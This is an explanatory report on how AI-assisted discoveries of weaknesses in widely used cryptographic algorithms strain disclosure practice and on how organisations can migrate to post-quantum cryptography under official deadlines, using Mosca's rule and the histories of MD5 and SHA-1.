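Coordinated disclosure suits software flaws because a small group can usually prepare a fix in private before the public learns of the problem. Few of these conditions hold for a weakness in a widely used algorithm.

| | The PHP flaws | A weakness in a common algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it | PHP's maintainers | Nobody alone: standards bodies, software companies and the owners of affected systems all have to act |
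| What users have to do | Install an update | Replace the algorithm, the keys and sometimes the hardware |
| Time needed | Two months of private preparation, then an update | Years |
| What users need to know | That an update exists | Which algorithm to replace |

The people who must respond to a weakness in an algorithm need information that would also help an attacker. The US government partly avoided this problem in December by telling everyone to move to post-quantum methods without identifying the weak algorithms, but the omission left organisations unsure where to start.

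A secret also becomes much harder to keep as more people learn it and as time passes. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month. If 20 people know, the secret has a 96% chance of lasting two months, but only a 62% chance of lasting two years. If 500 people know, the chance of it lasting two years is about six in a million. A real team might be far more careful, but if an algorithm is used across the internet, many more than 500 people would need to prepare.

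Even a vague hint can help others rediscover a weakness. Claude Mythos Preview improved the attack on weakened AES only after a researcher insisted that it keep trying. An official announcement that an attack exists could persuade anyone with a capable model to do the same, because it makes a long and expensive search look worthwhile even without revealing how the attack works. This may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the discovery dates as well as the methods, since others could use a date to estimate how capable a model has to be.

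The lattice papers were much easier to handle because the attack is useless at the key sizes people use. Anthropic showed them to outside cryptographers and the government and published them two weeks later. A practical attack on a deployed algorithm might have to stay secret for years, and there is no established procedure for that.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which assessed the lattice papers, is one attempt to create a procedure. It advises on how to disclose a break, tell those affected and prepare for future breaks. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Phong Nguyen, who works at two French research institutions.

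Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, announced the cryptographers' review group. Weis described it as independent and "not an Anthropic group". Members serve in a personal capacity. When Otto wrote on 29 November, the website did not explain how the group chooses cases, how it publishes findings or whether it has any formal authority.

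The members have the expertise to tell a serious attack from a harmless one, and their quick assessment of the lattice papers was useful. But many of the people best qualified to judge an attack also have a stake in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky helped design ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan is affiliated with Goldwasser's company. Excluding such people would make the group much weaker, so the group would do better to publish rules on declaring interests and on who may assess what.

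CIRG also depends on developers to bring it their findings. It has urged AI companies to cooperate, but it can't make them. Fourteen of its members work at US universities and none lists a Chinese affiliation, so a Chinese laboratory might be reluctant to share an undisclosed attack with it. An anonymous researcher with an open-weight model could at least ask it for advice, and giving such advice may be one of its most useful roles.

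### Who decides what stays secret

Soghoian, a privacy and security expert, objects to how little the public has learned about the December weaknesses. NIST did not link to its one short statement from its home page or news pages. Academic cryptographers have mostly been silent. As he understands it, those who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to more information if they spoke. The public therefore has to rely on hints from the NSA, an agency many cryptographers distrust.

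That distrust stems partly from the NSA's subversion of a NIST standard called Dual_EC_DRBG, which was revealed by documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022). The standard specified a way to generate the random numbers that encryption needs, and someone who knew a hidden relationship between two points on a curve could predict the output. Members of a closed standards committee had noticed the problem by 2004, but the public didn't learn of it until 2007, and that secrecy protected the people exploiting the weakness.

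Soghoian's criticism is much stronger against hiding the names of the affected algorithms than against hiding the method of attack. Few people need the method to protect themselves, and publishing it could be disastrous, but many organisations would benefit from knowing what to replace first. Naming the algorithms would give attackers some help, though Filippo Valsorda has already pointed them towards 256-bit elliptic curves with his reading of the NSA's advisory. If he is right, serious attackers probably have most of that help already, while many ordinary companies still don't know what to do. If he is wrong, companies may be fixing the wrong systems first. Officials may have reasons for silence that they can't share, but from outside the case for naming the algorithms looks fairly good.

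The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws its agencies find or keep them for spying. The process attracted attention in 2014 after Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. The NSA denied this. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, then published the questions that officials ask, such as how much important infrastructure uses the vulnerable system.

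These questions can also be asked about mathematics, as Heilman (2014) did for Dual_EC_DRBG. For a flaw in a common elliptic curve, the answer to the first question would favour disclosure, because so much depends on the curve. Daniel also asked how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw, and AI has made that more likely. But he also asked whether people can fix the flaw, and they can't fix an algorithm quickly. Officials would therefore need to decide whom to tell first, how much to tell them and when to tell everyone else, not just whether to disclose the flaw.

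It is less clear whether the process officially covers mathematical attacks. Soghoian thinks it probably doesn't, and that it favours secrecy even for ordinary flaws. If Soghoian is right, an agency that discovered how to break a widely used cipher might not have to go through the process to keep the discovery secret. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions, which seems reasonable when the whole economy bears the risk.

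The process also applies only to what the government does with its own knowledge. It doesn't determine what Anthropic or OpenAI publish, although both consulted the government closely about publication. Foreign laboratories have no reason to follow it.

### Agreed limits on capability

Every restriction above would work better if rival laboratories adopted it too. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. For a model that can break ciphers, the safeguards might include secure storage for its findings and an agreed way to disclose them.

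The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also measure danger to cryptography only indirectly, since extra training on mathematics could make a model much better at finding attacks while barely improving its predictions of ordinary text. A direct test of cryptanalysis would be more useful, but it might produce the attacks that the agreement was meant to control.

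An agreement would restrain a rival laboratory only if the rival joined and others could check that it complied. For open-weight models, the check would have to come before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

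## Replacing cryptography in time

Moving to an algorithm that an attack doesn't affect works no matter who finds the attack, including a foreign laboratory or someone with an open-weight model, while limits on models and publication work only on people who cooperate. For most organisations, this means replacing RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum methods, and NIST says its three finished standards are ready to use now. The difficulty is the time it takes. The NSA's October article *Post-Quantum Cryptography* compares the job to replacing every lock in a city that is still operating.

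### What a migration involves

The NSA's advisory of 2 December 2026 gives operators of national security systems six steps, which the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) summarises. A bank or a hospital would have to do much the same.

1. Make an inventory. Cryptography is in web servers, door passes, payment terminals and backup systems, often inside products whose buyers don't know it is there. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, tells federal agencies to automate the search where they can, because searching by hand often misses things.
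2. Change the settings for secure connections. TLS is the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. Operators should move to version 1.3, which can handle post-quantum key exchange, and switch off the weaker options.
3. Set up new certificate authorities that use post-quantum signatures.
4. Issue new certificates and sign existing software again.
5. Update firmware, the built-in software that starts a device.
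6. Decide what to do with equipment that nobody can update, and watch it closely until someone replaces it.

An operator can change some settings today, but nobody can issue new certificates until the new authorities exist. Completing the whole list takes months to years.

Key exchange has moved to post-quantum encryption fastest, and this encryption now protects the 70% of UK internet traffic that Whitehouse mentioned. It spread quickly because a few companies that make browsers or run large networks were able to switch it on for everyone through routine updates. Ordinary companies are moving more slowly. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, cites a forecast that only 27% of companies will deploy the necessary protection in good time.

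### Why signatures take longer

Two computers can change their key exchange without involving anyone else. They use ML-KEM if both support it and otherwise connect using the older method. Each pair that upgrades is immediately protected against someone recording the connection to decrypt later.

People who had no part in making a signature also have to be able to trust it. A browser accepts a bank's certificate because a certificate authority signed it, and it trusts the authority because the authority's root key came with the browser or device. To change algorithms, the authority has to create a new root, wait for software makers to distribute it, and issue new certificates under it. Websites then have to install those certificates while keeping the old ones for visitors whose devices don't have the new root.

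Even then, the new root protects nobody by itself. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that an attacker who can forge certificates under the old root can deceive every device that still trusts it, including devices that also trust the new one. Devices are protected only when they stop trusting the old root, which cuts off anyone who hasn't upgraded.

Post-quantum signatures are also much larger. A signature on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. Setting up a web connection can involve several signatures, and five of them would grow from 320 bytes to about 12,000. This hardly matters on a home broadband line, but it can be a problem for a small sensor with a slow radio link.

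Hardware is the slowest part to replace because a software update can't change an algorithm built into a chip. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Hurst suggests asking vendors to demonstrate how they would change the algorithm that verifies firmware. If the change would require a new circuit board, a customer who asks before buying can still choose another product.

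Replacing cryptography may be a smaller job than it sounds. Morgan Stern, who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, says existing hardware can often run the new algorithms. But an organisation won't know how much of its own equipment can until it finishes its inventory.

### The official deadlines

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, on 22 June 2026. Two days later Russell Vought, the government's budget director, issued memorandum M-26-15, which tells agencies how to carry out the order. Other organisations have set their own dates for replacing cryptography.

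| Deadline | Who | What they have to do or plan to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | US national security systems | Buy only new equipment that supports post-quantum algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish migrating their own systems, with critical ones earlier |
| 2029 | Google | Finish its own migration |
| 2 January 2030 | US federal agencies | Support TLS 1.3 |
| End of 2030 | US federal agencies | Use post-quantum key exchange in their most important systems |
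| 1 January 2031 | UK organisations with valuable data or critical systems | Finish the most important migration work |
| End of 2031 | US federal agencies | Use post-quantum signatures in their most important systems |
| 2035 | US federal agencies | Migrate everything else |

The order's 2030 deadline covers only key exchange, and only in important systems, though Otto describes the order as moving the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. The 2035 date comes from the memorandum. Neither the order's dates nor the memorandum's apply to national security systems, which follow the NSA's timetable and have to phase out older equipment by 2030.

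The order also aims to make government contractors comply by the end of 2030. That depends on a new purchasing rule, which officials have until 19 December 2026 to propose.

NIST influences a much wider group, because many companies follow its standards voluntarily. Its October report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), covers uses from signing software to encrypting email. Under its timetable, NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). Deprecated methods remain allowed, but users have to accept some risk. NIST will disallow both after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

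That timetable may not last. About five weeks later, on 3 December, NIST (2026) called it "both prudent and urgent" for the agency and other cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections, given how fast AI is improving. Companies planning around 2035 should allow for having less time.

Hurst gives a precedent that suggests agencies may miss these deadlines. The White House told agencies to adopt DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address book, by December 2009. Nearly 17 years later, NIST's scans still find federal domains without it. Anthropic and OpenAI's plan is more encouraging, because it would cut a migration of several years to about seven months. But they haven't finished, and both are young, rich companies that probably have little old hardware.

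### Mosca's rule

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test of whether an organisation has enough time to replace its cryptography. Let x be the number of years its data has to stay secret, y the number of years it needs to migrate, and z the number of years until somebody can carry out an attack. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data is exposed.

Suppose a hospital has to keep its records confidential for ten years and needs four years to migrate. It expects a code-breaking quantum computer in 15 years. The confidentiality and migration periods add up to 14 years, so it has a year to spare. Then an AI system finds a faster attack, and the hospital's estimate of the time until its encryption can be broken falls from 15 years to five.

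| | x | y | z | x + y − z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10 | 4 | 15 | −1 |
| After the discovery | 10 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| After the discovery, with a faster migration | 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A positive number in the last column is how many years' worth of traffic an eavesdropper could read while it is still confidential. After the discovery, that includes everything the hospital sends during the four years before it finishes migrating. It also includes the past five years of traffic. For example, a record sent three years ago must stay secret for seven more years, but the attack arrives in five.

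Hurrying is well worth doing because it protects three years' worth of traffic, but even a migration that finished today would leave the past five years exposed. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, the eavesdropper's recording contains the encrypted records and the public keys that the two sides exchanged, which is all the attack needs. The hospital can't change that recording by upgrading its servers or destroying its old keys. Matishak and Martin report that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

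People usually apply the rule to quantum computers, whose progress they can partly follow because laboratories publish how many quantum bits their machines have and how often those bits fail. Defenders may therefore get some years of warning. A mathematical discovery may give no such warning, because it needs no visible machine. The attack on HAWK took about 60 hours. After a sudden jump in AI mathematical ability, z can fall by a decade in a week, while x stays the same and y falls only as fast as people can replace equipment.

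The rule also requires a value for z, which outsiders can't estimate for the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept secret. A hospital could instead test its plan against several values. If its data must stay secret for ten years and the plan fails for every z below 14 years, the hospital can tell that it should change its key exchange first without knowing which value is right.

For most signatures, x can be ignored, because a forged signature does harm only if somebody still accepts it. An organisation that stops trusting the old algorithm before the attack arrives loses nothing. The NSA calls the danger of being late "trust now, forge later". An electricity meter with a 15-year life and a verification key that nobody can change has a y of 15 years, however quickly its owner updates everything else.

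### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic and OpenAI have given defenders a head start by keeping the December weaknesses secret. That head start lasts until someone less cooperative has a model that can find the same weaknesses.

The time open-weight models take to catch up gives a rough estimate of how long the head start lasts. In October 2026 Epoch AI put them six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In early December Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of about three months on general benchmarks in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Both figures are for publicly available closed models, but the December weaknesses were found with unreleased ones. If those are six months ahead of the public models, which is only a guess, the total head start is nine to 13 months.

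| | Months from early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models match today's best public models | 3 to 7 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI finish their own migration | Up to 7 |
| Open-weight models match today's unreleased models (a guess) | 9 to 13 |
| Federal deadline for key exchange in important systems | 49 |
| Federal deadline for signatures in important systems | 61 |
| Federal deadline for everything else | About 109 |

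A well-run company could replace its key exchange before the head start ends, but the federal deadline for doing so is three years after that. Replacing signatures and hardware would take even longer.

The estimate could be too pessimistic. Neither lag measures cryptanalysis, and someone with a capable model still has to find an attack. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000 at customer prices, and the researcher knew which scheme to target. Carrying out an attack on a deployed algorithm may cost far more than finding it, and downloading a model doesn't give a criminal the computing power to do so.

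It could also be too optimistic, because a rival laboratory doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model. Anthropic and OpenAI point out in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones. A foreign laboratory's model could already be closer than any the public can download.

### How long MD5 and SHA-1 took to retire

The retirement of MD5 and SHA-1, two older hash functions, suggests that long delays are normal. Signature schemes normally sign a file's hash, which serves as its fingerprint, instead of the whole file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious file with the same hash (a collision), a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the malicious one.

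Hans Dobbertin found collisions in a central component of MD5 in 1996, and cryptographers began advising people to stop using it. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions for the whole function in 2004. Four years later, another group used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to create a fake certificate authority that browsers trusted. In 2012, investigators discovered that the spyware Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as an update from Microsoft. In 2024, 28 years after Dobbertin's result, researchers broke a network login protocol that still relied on MD5.

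The replacement of SHA-1 went better, but it came only just in time. In 2005 Wang and colleagues showed how to find a collision in about 2^69 steps instead of the expected 2^80, though even 2^69 was too many for anyone to try at the time. Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities in January 2017, a month before researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first collision. NIST plans to finish retiring SHA-1 at the end of 2030, 25 years after the first serious attack.

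Browser makers were able to drop SHA-1 a few weeks before attackers broke it, because the attack took 12 years to become practical. AI may shorten that time, since models that find a theoretical attack can also be used to improve it. SHA-1 was also easier to replace than today's signatures are. SHA-256 does the same job and its fingerprint is only 12 bytes longer, while a post-quantum signature is dozens of times larger than the one it replaces.

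Automatic updates are more common now, which should make it easier to replace cryptography on ordinary computers and phones. The SHA-1 case also suggests that firm deadlines from browser makers work better than general advice. Website operators had known about the weakness for years, but many switched only when their visitors were about to see warnings.

### Preparing for the next surprise

Organisations could move to ML-KEM and then learn that somebody has found a weakness in it too. Cryptographers have three main ways to limit the damage, and each has a drawback.

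A hybrid scheme uses an old method and a new one together, as many connections already do with X25519 and ML-KEM. The two computers agree on one secret with each method, then combine both secrets to produce the session key. If the new ML-KEM code has a bug that leaks its secret, X25519 still protects the connection as well as it did before.

For key exchange, the second layer adds little data. X25519 adds 32 bytes to messages of more than 1,000 bytes, or about 3%. Vought nevertheless calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", because they need more code and testing, and somebody eventually has to remove the old half. The extra work seems worthwhile for data that must stay secret for years, since nobody can add the second layer to traffic that an attacker has already recorded. Two years earlier, Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed Curve25519, took a similar view in *NISTIR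 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), asking NIST to phase out elliptic curves much faster but to keep allowing them alongside post-quantum methods. Ivezic reports that the final version gives hybrid key exchange a route to official validation.

Hybrid signatures are less useful. They add protection only if the recipient checks both signatures, so a device that understands only the old kind gets no benefit. Ordinary websites also need them less, because they can replace a broken signature algorithm, and the break doesn't expose traffic recorded earlier. Hybrid signatures make more sense for firmware keys that have to last 20 years.

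NIST (2025) defines crypto-agility as the ability to replace algorithms while preserving security and keeping operations running. A program built this way might read the name of its algorithm from a settings file, so an administrator can change one line instead of waiting for a new version. Systems that store keys must also handle the new key types. Crypto-agility shortens every later migration, reducing y in Mosca's rule.

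But a system that accepts several algorithms may let an attacker force it to use the weakest one. In 2015 researchers showed that they could make modern browsers and servers use 512-bit keys, which software still supported because of US export rules from the 1990s. Vought therefore wants agencies to be able to restrict devices to acceptable algorithms. An agile system has to make it as easy to remove an old method as to add a new one. Hurst also recommends practising changes on working systems, because an untested procedure for changing algorithms may not work in an emergency.

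Backup algorithms help only if they rely on different mathematics from the algorithms they replace. Vought describes the hash-based SLH-DSA as a robust fallback for signatures. For key exchange, the backup is HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. HQC sends about four times as much data as ML-KEM at the lowest security level, so most website operators won't want to use it every day, but they could install and test it in advance. In August, researchers with help from AI weakened McEliece, which also relies on error-correcting codes. Somebody should check whether any of the ideas in that attack apply to HQC before people depend on it, although the attack doesn't show that HQC is weak.

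### The danger of a rushed change

The R Street Institute distinguishes between starting a migration immediately and trying to finish it immediately. Starting means finding money and making the inventory now. Trying to finish immediately means putting new algorithms on equipment that can't handle them, which would almost certainly cause outages. A hospital that loses its records system for a day because of a faulty certificate may harm more patients than an eavesdropper would.

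New code also brings new bugs, such as the flaw in libgcrypt's ML-DSA code. An organisation that rushes out a bad version could replace a weakness that only a government has the resources to exploit with one that any competent criminal can use.

Federal agencies avoid some of this risk by buying cryptographic products that an official programme has tested, but only 16 post-quantum implementations had passed by September 2026. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that NIST had lost more than 700 jobs since 2025, 89 of them at the laboratory responsible for this testing. The June order gives NIST until 19 December to speed up the process. Skipping the tests would be quicker, but the government would then rely on unchecked code in the systems it most wants to protect.

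Private infrastructure has no single deadline or budget. The R Street Institute expects power companies, water suppliers and similar operators to migrate unevenly because their funding and technical skill vary so much. It recommends setting priorities by how sensitive the data is, how critical the system is and how feasible the change would be.

Most organisations should probably start with hybrid key exchange wherever their software already supports it. It protects new traffic from attackers who record it now to decrypt later, and if it causes trouble, an administrator can usually switch it off the same day. A new root key or a firmware update is much harder to reverse, so it needs more testing. Organisations should still give early priority to replacing the keys that sign updates for many devices, because one forged update could reach all of them. An operator who can't replace an old controller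 for five years can at least disconnect it from the internet.
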